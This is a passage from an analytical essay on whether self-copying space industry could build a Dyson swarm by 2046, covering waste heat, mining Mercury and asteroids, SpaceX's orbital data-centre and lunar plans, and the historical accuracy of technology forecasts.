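Those radiators would weigh only about 1% as much as the swarm. Refining the whole swarm in a year at 100 megajoules per kilogram would mean shedding about three watts of heat per kilogram of product. Shubov quotes 2.5 to 4 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt of heat, at the exhaust temperatures of engines that have already been tested.

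The drawback is that builders must lift the waste rock too. Mercury is mostly iron, but the iron is mainly in the core. By Smith's figures, the crust is 1% iron, 7% aluminium and 10% magnesium. If builders use only the aluminium and magnesium, they must lift about six kilograms of crust for each kilogram of metal. The heat from these launches would still take only two and a half months to radiate away at 1,000 kelvin for a 1% swarm of 10-gram foil, but about 20 years for a full swarm.

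The amount of digging falls just as much. Removing all of Mercury in one year would mean taking 500 tonnes an hour from every square metre of its surface. A 1% swarm needs roughly the top 120 metres, which over the same year is about 40 kilograms an hour from each square metre. Mining would still have to run day and night across the entire planet, but a machine working at that rate is conceivable.

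Material is easier to lift from asteroids than from a planet because asteroids have almost no gravity. Thousands of separate asteroids also have far more surface from which to radiate heat than a single body of the same total mass, and Sandberg mentions heat as one reason to mine them. Harry lists the asteroid belt's mass as 2 × 10²¹ kilograms, over four times what a full swarm of 10 grams per square metre needs at 0.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

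But sunlight in the belt is about 46 times weaker than at that distance, so the early mines would grow more slowly or depend on power beamed from further in. The collectors also couldn't stay in the belt, because a full 10-gram swarm there would need ten times as much material as the belt contains. Reflective foil could use the pressure of sunlight to spiral inwards, but by a rough calculation a 10-gram sheet would take about four years to arrive, which is a long time on a twenty-year schedule. thequantummilkman suggests starting on Mercury and switching to the asteroids once the planet can't take any more heat, which seems sensible.

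Some of the other ideas in the blog post are less convincing. One is to store the heat inside Mercury. Refining a 1% swarm would warm the planet by only about three degrees if the heat spread evenly, but heat travels only about 25 metres through rock in ten years. Another is to use metal scoops that swing low over the surface and catch rock thrown a few hundred metres up. About half of the energy would end up as heat in the scoop, which could cool down in space. This would help with launch heat, but that is the smaller problem.

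### Other published designs

Smith's Mars swarm is the smallest of these designs but has the firmest dates. He thinks construction could start by 2040. Factories on the surface of Mars would build mirror satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would put them into orbit, where they would reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground.

He admits that Mercury gets 23 times as much sunlight as Mars. But by his figures, getting a spacecraft into orbit around Mercury takes a change in speed of 12.6 kilometres per second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. Mars also has milder temperatures, more iron in its crust and a thin atmosphere that helps with landing. These are good reasons to choose Mars if you are shipping equipment from the Earth with the rockets of the 2030s, but they matter much less if one shipment can copy itself fifty times.

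The abstract of his paper gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77% "of the Sun's 3.85 × 10²⁶ W output". These percentages can only describe how much of the sunlight reaching the satellites becomes useful power, because the swarm he designed does not capture around 1% of the Sun's output. A reader skimming the abstract could think it does.

Smith's design also cannot scale up to 1% of the Sun's output. It sends all its power to the ground on Mars, and that much would heat the surface to about 26,000 kelvin. The satellites do focus sunlight onto Mars with mirrors, so the LessWrong critic's law applies to them, and they could never make the planet hotter than the surface of the Sun, which is about 5,800 kelvin.

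Shubov's factory starts more modestly, with astronauts or remote operators running it and Earth supplying the most complicated parts. He estimates that after about 50 doublings it would produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, just under 1% of the Sun's output. It would have to double every 4.8 months from the first day to reach that within twenty years. The finished civilisation would weigh 10²² kilograms, about 2,000 times as much as a 1% swarm of 10-gram foil, because it includes homes for ten quadrillion people. Shubov acknowledges that the technology for a fully self-copying factory may be far beyond what we can imagine now.

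In a paper published in July 2026, Harry says a swarm built from Mercury would take "a matter of decades", but he doesn't calculate the time. He gives a schedule for a different structure, a giant tether made of carbon from Ceres that would hold a sunshade in place. He estimates that 50 years would be enough if drones started by making one tonne a year and doubled their capacity annually. The tether would weigh 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, slightly more than the 1% foil swarm. To make that much between the end of 2032 and the end of 2046, the drones would have to double their capacity about every three months.

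## How long the inventing, testing and first factories would take

Most of the schedules above start with machines that can already copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, and the twenty years must also include the time needed to invent and test them. The earlier calculations assumed three years between the arrival of capable AI and the first working factories. Whether that is realistic depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than building and testing.

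### What faster thinking can't speed up

AI could design, simulate and plan much faster than people do. It could compare thousands of designs at once and write the control software before the hardware arrives. That would not make other steps any faster.

Engineers still have to show, for example, that the battery catalyst in Binder's solar design can last a year. They can run it for a year or age it faster, usually with extra heat, but the faster test is reliable only if heat causes the same faults as normal aging.

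Travel would also slow the work. The most fuel-efficient route to Mars takes about eight and a half months, and the planets line up for it only every 26 months. A factory on Mars might wait over two years to replace a broken part it couldn't make itself. The Moon is about three days away, so it is a much better place to test designs that might fail.

Some faults show up only when the machine runs. Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, had several such faults in 2026. Four of the booster's engines failed to relight for landing in May, and five failed in July (The Tribune's *SpaceX launches 13th Starship test, briefly deploys first upgraded Starlinks*). In September, one engine on each stage shut down early, though the rocket still reached orbit (Universe Today's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). In November, the returning booster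 developed a problem that SpaceX didn't specify, diverted to the Gulf of Mexico and exploded there (UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit*).

Better simulations might have caught some of these faults before launch. But the flights were roughly two months apart, so even an AI that diagnosed each failure in an afternoon would have had to wait for the next rocket.

Building times can shrink, though, when someone is in a hurry. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, says the company got the first part of its Colossus data centre running in 122 days and gives the industry benchmark as about two years. The comparison overstates the saving, because SpaceX moved into an existing factory and the benchmark is for a site built from nothing. Still, such a large difference suggests that ordinary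 building times are a poor guide to the minimum, at least for things people already know how to build.

### Why ten times the thinking isn't ten times the speed

Suppose people working at their usual pace would need ten years to build the first self-copying factory. The years in the table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Human pace | Thinking ten times faster | Also half as many test rounds |
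|---|---|---|---|
| Design, simulation and planning | 4 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| Four one-year rounds of building and testing | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Building and delivering the first factory | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Total | 10 years | 6.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Speed-up of the whole project | – | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |

If a share p of the project is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

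1 / (1 − p + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program. If thinking makes up 40% of the work (p = 0.4), even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 1.7 times faster. If it made up 90%, thinking ten times faster would make the project 5.3 times faster.

The last column shows why being smarter could matter more than being faster. Once thinking takes only 0.4 years, speeding it up further can save less than five months, while simulations good enough to replace two prototypes would save two years. Running many tests in parallel would also shorten the testing.

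If AI arrives at the end of 2031 and final assembly takes no time, capturing 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046 would require industry to double every 1.6 months after a ten-year project. The required doubling time would be 2.8 months after a 6.4-year project and 3.4 months after a 4.4-year project. All three are shorter than four months, the fastest doubling time in Binder's estimate for existing methods.

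Daniel Kokotajlo, in his forum comments as kokotajlod, suggests spreading the uncertainty about how much testing AI would need over many orders of magnitude of computing and experiments. You might give a 5% chance that the first tenfold increase in resources is enough, then give the next one 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. Twenty tenfold increases would then give a 64% chance of success. This is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but the 5% is only an illustration, and someone who picked 20% would pass 64% by the fifth increase.

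His critic in that exchange thought history gave better guidance. He wrote that world-changing technologies almost always took a long time to build after people became able to build them, and that the first versions were bad. That pattern would suggest a slow start for a self-copying factory, whose first version might need constant repair and deliveries from Earth.

### Epoch AI's three steps

Epoch AI wants researchers to estimate this kind of difficulty for one technology at a time. Its procedure has three steps:

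1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is an interstellar probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State the assumptions about AI. You might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one H100, a chip made by Nvidia, to run. Or you could specify how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what machinery they control.
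3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers would then vary the assumptions, such as how fast the AIs work. If AIs working at human speed needed eight years and AIs working a hundred times faster needed seven, physical work would account for most of the delay.

People have already forecast the effects of advanced AI, but Epoch AI argues that most of these forecasts are not about how quickly AI could develop new technologies. They predict other things, such as GDP, which could even fall during full automation despite explosive growth in every ordinary sense. The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which has produced detailed plans for technologies such as nanotechnology and brain emulation, but usually no estimate of how much sooner a large number of AIs could complete them.

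The second objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. The third is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI's answer, described earlier, is to start with AIs as good as human experts. That works well for showing that something is feasible, but less well for showing that it would be slow, since a smarter AI might need fewer experiments.

A study of a Dyson swarm would first need to define the seed factory, including its mass, its power supply and the parts it can import. The study could then assume, say, a million expert-level AIs with robots as skilled as a good mechanic, and estimate how many prototypes they would need. Binder's solar study doesn't cover this, so the three years assumed for the first factories aren't based on such an estimate.

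### The record of exploratory engineering

Epoch AI answers the second objection with two examples of engineering analysis done long before the machines were built. In addition to his 1903 work on liquid-fuelled rockets, Tsiolkovsky worked out that gunpowder wouldn't get a rocket into space. About 19 years before the technology existed, Arthur C. Clarke proposed placing three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone calls almost everywhere.

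These are hand-picked successes, and Epoch AI warns that the record might look much worse if someone could count the failures.

A third, less favourable case is the mass driver, an electromagnetic track for throwing lunar ore into space, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in 1974. According to David's *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*, O'Neill built a prototype with Henry Kolm and student volunteers, and later versions indicated that a 160-metre track could launch material off the Moon. The team believed that a track several kilometres long could deliver 600,000 tons a year.

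Nobody has built a mass driver on the Moon in the 52 years since O'Neill proposed it. He may well have been right that it would work, and the US Navy now launches aircraft with a related machine. But the project lacked cheap transport to the Moon and a customer, and a better design would not have provided either. Exploratory engineering can therefore be right that a machine would work without helping anyone predict when it will be built.

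### SpaceX's plans for orbit and the Moon

SpaceX may now be a customer for the mass driver. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, to launch up to a million satellites carrying AI computers. The company called this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's public notice (2026).

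In its June prospectus, SpaceX expected to start launching these satellites "as early as 2028". It aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo annually. That is about 135 times the 7,400 tonnes its Falcon rockets had put into orbit in total by the end of March 2026. At Starship's intended 100 tonnes per flight, it would take 10,000 flights a year, or more than one an hour. After the September flight, Musk said hourly flights were two to three years away.

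The constellation, now called Starmind, would still be tiny compared with a Dyson swarm. Each satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of power (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*), so a million of them would have up to 250 gigawatts. That is a little over 1% of the world's present energy supply, and it would have to double about 44 times to reach 1% of the Sun's output.

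Musk's plans for the Moon are far larger. In February 2026, David reports, he wrote that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". On 31 October he put the figure at a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) a year, the top of his earlier range, according to The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute*.

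At the prospectus's 100 kilowatts per tonne, a petawatt a year would mean launching ten billion tonnes a year. That would take almost 17,000 mass drivers of the size O'Neill's team had in mind, though lighter satellites would need fewer. Terafab, SpaceX's chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, has a long-term goal of one terawatt of computing hardware a year, a thousandth of what the Moon plan needs.

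Even so, the plan wouldn't capture a noticeable share of the Sun's output. If it added a petawatt of capacity every year and the satellites never wore out, reaching 1% would take nearly four billion years. The plan leads to a swarm only if the lunar factories also keep building more factories.

The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* quotes Musk saying that SpaceX could potentially build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years. In August he told investors that robotic satellite factories there would arrive "faster than you think", according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*.

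Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Kovac he didn't find lunar manufacturing ludicrous and noted that NASA plans a permanent moon base by 2032. He also thought it made economic sense because, he said, fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. That reason is doubtful, since the fuel for today's rockets costs far less than the hardware.

The prospectus is much more cautious than Musk. It says that some of the necessary technologies "do not exist" and that the timeline for the lunar economy and the 100-gigawatt goal "may be difficult or impossible to determine". The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that companies have to list such risks and that doing so also protects them from lawsuits. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that SpaceX doubts its own plan, but they describe the state of the technology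 accurately.

### What had flown by December 2026

Starship reached orbit twice, in September and November, and released 26 Starlink internet satellites each time. After the second flight, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

Google put a prototype satellite carrying its own AI chips into orbit on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 1 October. Its team made contact and reported that the satellite was working as expected (Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*). The start-up Starcloud also had a test satellite in orbit, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX отримала дозвіл на запуск мільйона супутників для космічних дата-центрів* (2026).

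SpaceX had launched no Starmind satellites. Mediasat reports that the company planned to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than the date in the prospectus. The Moon had no factory or mass driver, and no hardware in orbit could build copies of itself.

Musk's earlier predictions are a reason to treat his dates with care. The table lists a few well-known ones and a recent forecast from the prospectus, so it isn't a representative sample of his predictions.

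| Prediction | Made in | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket | 2011 | 2013 | 2018 |
| First cargo ships land on Mars | 2017 | 2022 | Not yet |
| Starship reaches orbit | September 2019 | Within six months | September 2026 |
| Starship starts delivering cargo to orbit | June 2026 | Second half of 2026 | September 2026 |

The one Musk prediction that came true on time was made a few months ahead, about a rocket that had already flown twelve times. The others show that SpaceX can succeed at something difficult years after he said it would. That record is a good reason to expect orbital data centres later than he predicts, but not to expect that they will never fly. It is little help in forecasting self-copying lunar factories, because SpaceX has never built anything like them.

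### Would data centres in orbit work?

Sunlight is the main attraction. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says a satellite in low orbit can generate up to eight times as much solar power as the same equipment on the ground. Sceptics quoted by Formosa Deportiva worry about cooling, radiation, debris, and the cost and scarcity of launches.

*xAI Blasts Off* relays an Associated Press report that shedding the heat in a vacuum would require novel technology. The radiation formula used earlier for Mercury provides a check. Szondy gives each Starmind satellite a radiator of 110 square metres. If both sides radiate and all 250 kilowatts reach the radiator as heat, each square metre of surface must shed about 1,140 watts. The radiator would have to be at about 376 kelvin, or 103°C, not counting heat from the Sun and the Earth.

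The chips would have to be even hotter, around or above the limit for most of today's chips. At half the power, the radiator could run at about 43°C, a comfortable temperature. Cooling therefore needs a large radiator but no new physics, and 250 kilowatts seems more like a peak load than a steady one.

The cost is harder to judge. According to The Next Web, Google's analysis suggests that launch costs may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, when orbital data centres would cost about as much as the energy for those on the ground. Google is building such satellites itself, so it isn't neutral, but it is much less optimistic than Musk, who wrote in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

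NASA figures quoted by SpaceX put the launch cost of the first Falcon 9 at about $2,700 per kilogram, compared with a historical average of $18,500. SpaceX wants Starship to cut the historical average by at least 99%, to $185 or less. Reaching that target would meet Google's threshold. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) adds that the energy and economic benefits at this scale remain unproven.

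If Starmind satellites last about five years, as Mediasat says the new Starlinks will, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working.

Orbital data centres matter for a Dyson swarm mostly because they give companies a commercial reason to build cheap rockets and, perhaps, factories on the Moon. If the data centres lose money, a government or a very rich enthusiast would have to pay for the rockets and factories instead.

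### Who would want a swarm, and who could stop it?

SpaceX's business case is to power AI without relying on crowded electricity grids, which doesn't require anything near a Dyson swarm. Musk's ambitions go further. The prospectus says that some of his shares vest only if the company meets performance conditions. It also says he will control shareholder votes, so other investors would find it hard to stop him spending money on the Moon.

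A government might want a swarm to gain power over its rivals. Jordan Stone argued in his exchange with Kokotajlo that a country far behind the leading economy could overtake it by starting a swarm. He thought this might work if the country already had mines and factories in space and its rivals were too busy competing on Earth.

The arithmetic supports him. A country that can build only a seed a hundredth the size of its rival's is fewer than seven doublings behind. If both industries double every four months, starting 27 months earlier makes up the difference.

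David T replied that the huge research effort needed to close the technology gap quickly would be conspicuous. He also doubted that one country could keep permanent control, because sending power across planetary distances would be difficult and radiation would cause constant damage. His first point is stronger, because rivals would probably notice the project while it still depended on a few launch sites and chip factories.

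Other countries would have good reasons to interfere. The owner of a swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's output would have almost 200 billion times as much power as the whole world uses now. If the collectors surrounded the Sun evenly inside the Earth's orbit, they would also block about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would cool it by very roughly one to two degrees. The builders could steer the collectors out of the way, but other countries would have to trust them to keep doing it.

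The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or planets as territory and makes them responsible for supervising their companies in space. Since 2015, American law has let US companies own what they mine there. Neither the treaty nor the American law makes clear whether a company may mine a planet until nothing is left, and no international body could force a powerful country to stop.

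So far, competition has helped builders get permission. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application, partly because of the risk of collisions. The FCC approved it on 25 November 2026, less than ten months after SpaceX applied. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the project would "reinforce our economic leadership". The licence requires SpaceX to have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040.

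The Next Web reports that Blue Origin has also applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites. At this stage, each new competitor gives regulators another reason to approve such projects, because a data centre in orbit looks like an ordinary business. A self-copying factory that could outgrow the Earth's economy within a few years would look more like a weapon, and governments might delay it with export bans, sabotage or long negotiations. In the example where the first factory takes 6.4 years, a two-year delay would cut the permitted doubling time from 2.8 months to 2.1.

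## Rules of thumb for doubting technology predictions, and their record

Few people who dismiss the idea of a Dyson swarm by 2046 have worked through doubling times and waste heat. Most rely on a rule of thumb, such as "it sounds like science fiction" or "large projects always run late." Such rules save time, and anyone who applies them to every startling prediction will usually be right, but the rules can still be useless for judging a particular prediction.

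### A rule that is almost always right

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a security guard who checks for robbers whenever he hears a noise. It is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is then right almost every night, but a rock with "it's the wind" painted on it would be right just as often. In another of the essay's stories, a queen asks experts whether a volcano will erupt. The honest ones hesitate because the lava always looks a bit odd. Their rivals secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING", and they have the better record until the volcano erupts.

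Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is wrong with the rock:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer if the prediction is true) / P(answer if it is false).

Suppose people make 10,000 startling predictions and 100 of them come true. Someone who rejects them all is right 99% of the time. But he gives the same answer to true and false predictions, so the fraction equals 1 and his answer doesn't change the odds that a prediction is true. A sceptic who studies each prediction might take seriously 70 of the 100 true ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones.

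| | Rejects everything | Studies each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 99% | 95% |
| Chance that a rejected prediction is true | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance that a prediction taken seriously is true | – | 12% |

The careful sceptic makes five times as many mistakes, but she is the only one worth asking, because when she takes a prediction seriously, its chance of being true rises from 1% to 12%. That might be enough to justify preparing for it.

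Alexander also warns that when several experts repeat the same rule, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Five independent sceptical opinions that each cut the odds to a third would lower a 1% chance to about 0.004%, but the chance would stay at 1% if all five people were only repeating the rule.

The blogger Zvi, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that an answer that is almost always right is sometimes all you want. He has a point, because someone who reads a hundred startling predictions a year can't study them all and can sensibly start by giving each a low probability. But it is a mistake to treat that starting point as something learned about a particular prediction.

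### "It sounds like science fiction"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for judging a claim unlikely because it doesn't resemble anything familiar. The heuristic summarises everyday experience, which is usually a good guide, but it can go wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and won't consider it because he thinks monkeys obviously can't turn into humans.

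Yudkowsky thinks the rule fails when people know the underlying laws and can calculate the answer. For example, most things fall when you let go of them, but anyone who understands why can work out that a helium balloon will rise. He thinks the rule also fails over periods long enough for the world to look different, such as fifty years. He even claimed that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know".

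Some of his readers objected that he was counting only the absurd things that happened. One remembered a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had come close. Another calculated how much overconfidence can worsen a forecast. Suppose you call ten claims absurd, meaning 1% likely, and one comes true. You gave that set of outcomes about a quarter of the probability you would have given it by calling each claim 10% likely, because the one miss outweighs your extra confidence in the nine correct dismissals.

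People have already done much of the work of calculating whether physics permits a Dyson swarm. Heat ruled out Armstrong and Sandberg's plan as written, but not a thin swarm that captures 1% of the Sun's output. The strangeness of the idea therefore adds little evidence about whether a swarm is physically possible. It is a stronger reason to doubt the predicted date, because there is far less to base a calculation on.

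### "Twenty years away"

People say that some technologies are always twenty years away. They suspect that nobody knows how to build them, and that forecasters choose twenty years because it is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check.

The statistician I. J. Good's forecasts fit the pattern well. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, found several of them when he checked the original sources of early AI forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine-made science in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away. The definitions differ a little, but over those 11 years his predicted date moved about 15 years later.

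Other researchers were less optimistic than people now remember. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Muehlhauser also found that writers exaggerate the best-known quotations. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work "within twenty years", but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

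Predictions about fusion power and space exploration have also missed their dates. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, quotes two from Arthur C. Clarke. In 1960 Clarke imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. In 1949 he expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

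The rule works best on predicted dates that rest on a hunch. One sign of a hunch is that the date moves back a year for every year that passes. The rule works badly on dates that come from a measured trend. It also treats all sceptics alike. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in 1965, and an earlier critic, Mortimer Taube, both doubted rapid progress, but only Dreyfus's argument would have helped anyone see what AI research was missing. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. Taube argued that a theorem in logic made machine intelligence impossible. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because the same argument would seem to rule out human intelligence.

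In this debate, "twenty years" is a deadline for judging a claim, and hardly anyone forecasts a Dyson swarm for exactly 2046. The rule is a better objection to someone who repeatedly predicts that a technology is twenty years away.

### "Large projects run late"

This rule has the most data behind it. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) defines megaprojects as complex ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more and take many years to develop and build. Nine in ten go over budget, Flyvbjerg reports in an article for the Cato Institute, and overruns of more than 50% after inflation are not uncommon. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than planned, Boston's Big Dig road tunnels 220% more and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more. The Suez Canal's overrun was over 1,900%, according to a 2023 Social Science Space piece of the same title as the 2014 paper.

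The average overrun doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, quotes Flyvbjerg and his co-author Dan Gardner as saying that only 18% of computing projects overrun by more than half, but that those projects, on average, cost 447% more than planned. The article also notes that the Big Dig was finished a decade late.

If AI arrives in five years but the first self-copying factories take another four and a half years, instead of the three assumed earlier, the longest doubling time that still meets the twenty-year deadline falls from 3.8 months to 3.4. If the factories' schedule overruns by the same proportion as the costs of those worst computing projects, they take more than sixteen years, and the deadline passes before they start work.

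These figures describe approved projects, and the famous examples all got built, so they are strong evidence that a project will be late but weak evidence that it will never happen. They also apply better to the first factory than to the swarm. A tunnel is dug once, in ground nobody has fully surveyed, whereas a swarm consists of billions of similar collectors, so builders who find a fault in the first thousand can fix it in the rest.

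### "Exponentials level off"

The economist John Kay writes in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected the trends of 1966 in new materials, transport and drugs would have predicted far more than happened. The one large exception was electronics, where they would have predicted too little.

A simple model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve. If N is the size of an industry, r its early growth rate and K the ceiling, then

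growth per year = r × N × (1 − N/K).

While N is small, the last bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the industry is only about 1% smaller than it would be without a limit, and at half the ceiling it is half the size it would otherwise be. So the growth curve shows little sign of the ceiling until the industry gets close to it, and a sceptic who doesn't know K can't say when growth will slow.

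Some values of K for automated industry come from physics, such as Binder's limit of about 300 times today's energy use if solar film covered all the land. An industry ten times today's size would be at 3% of that limit and still growing almost exponentially. After five more doublings, it would run out of land. "Exponentials level off" is therefore a good objection to forecasts of millionfold growth on Earth. To make the same objection to growth in space, sceptics have to name another limit, such as waste heat, a rare material or a lack of customers.

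People also often underestimate how fast technology will advance. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that people tend to project progress in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually "far too conservative".

### "The proponent gains from the claim"

Flyvbjerg calls misinformation about costs, schedules and benefits the norm in megaprojects. He argues that the projects that look best on paper win approval, and that these tend to be the ones whose promoters underestimated the costs most. AI researchers have admitted to a similar pressure. Patrick Winston recalled in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers were "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

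The rule fails when people treat a motive as evidence that a claim is false. In 1913, American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for selling shares on the promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. He stood to gain and the promise sounded absurd, but AT&T engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris two years later.

If a promoter would make the same claim whether or not it was true, then by Bayes' rule the claim is no evidence either way, and it should be ignored rather than treated as a reason for doubt. Musk's promises of lunar factories therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, but his engineers' test results should. Critics can have motives too. Competitors may want a licence refused, and pundits may have staked their reputations on slow progress.

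### "Nothing like it has happened before"

Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* examines how this rule failed for nuclear energy. Under natural conditions, a chain reaction in uranium dies out. Sandberg argues that even solid evidence of this kind supports a general conclusion only if the conditions can't be changed or the result extends smoothly to new ones. Neither was true of the chain reaction, because physicists could add a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and could make plutonium.

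People often cite Enrico Fermi as a sceptic who misjudged a new technology. According to his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939 and explained that he meant about 10%. He then ran the experiments and built the first reactor in 1942. Wilbur Wright, another common example, later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

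These stories show that even the leading expert can be too pessimistic shortly before a success. They don't show how often pessimists are wrong, because people pick stories in which the pessimist was wrong. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the innovations very likely by 2000. Those who doubted these predictions were right, but people rarely quote them. Sceptics are selective too when they repeat the *Life* quotation and leave out the 42% who thought human-level AI was more than fifty years off.

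Nick Szabo offers a more useful version of the rule on his blog, Unenumerated (2009). He suggests looking for an easier project that would deliver much of the same value and asking why nobody has done it. For example, people who propose permanent cities at sea should explain why no communities live permanently on cruise ships. The easier version of a self-copying factory on Mercury is one on Earth, with air, roads and spare parts nearby, and nobody has built that either. Defenders of the fast case can answer that the missing part is AI good enough to run such a factory. That answer is reasonable and can be tested, because if it is right, self-copying factories should appear on Earth soon after such AI does.

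### How long-range forecasts have scored

Finding out how often startling predictions come true requires a large sample of them, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Several researchers have tried to collect one.

| Forecasts | Scored by | Years ahead | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 technologies listed by Kahn and Wiener | Albright | up to 33 | about 45% |
| – computers and communication | Albright | up to 33 | about 80% |
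| – every other field | Albright | up to 33 | 50% or less |
| 81 military technologies | Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | 76% |
| – information technologies | Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | 87% |
| – physical technologies | Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | 65% |
| Isaac Asimov | Arb Research | 30 or more | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb Research | 30 or more | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | Arb Research | 30 or more | 32% |

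For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to rate Kahn and Wiener's list. The raters used a five-point scale from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener seem to have been 90–95% confident in their forecasts. If so, they were extremely overconfident, since 45% of the forecasts were accurate. He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so it is hard to say how difficult the forecasts were.

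*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army technologists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit for near misses. The result is less impressive than it looks because a forecast passed if someone anywhere in the world had a tested prototype or was using the system experimentally. By that standard, one working collector in orbit might count as success for a forecast of Dyson swarm technology.

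They also cite a study by Fye and colleagues with a much harsher test, which a forecast passed only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the stated year. For a forecast made in 2026 for 2046, the event would have to happen between 2040 and 2052. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed. Much of the gap between 76% and 14% may come from the difference between checking whether something exists and checking whether it arrived on time.

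Karnofsky commissioned the third study, by Arb Research, to learn whether to trust long-range forecasts about AI. He picked Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for their accuracy. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and had contractors score hundreds of predictions. Most predictions had no date, and Arb usually assigned these the author's average time horizon, so the results are weak evidence about timing. Only 18 of the resolved predictions were about technology, hard to make and clearly dated, and 11 of those came true.

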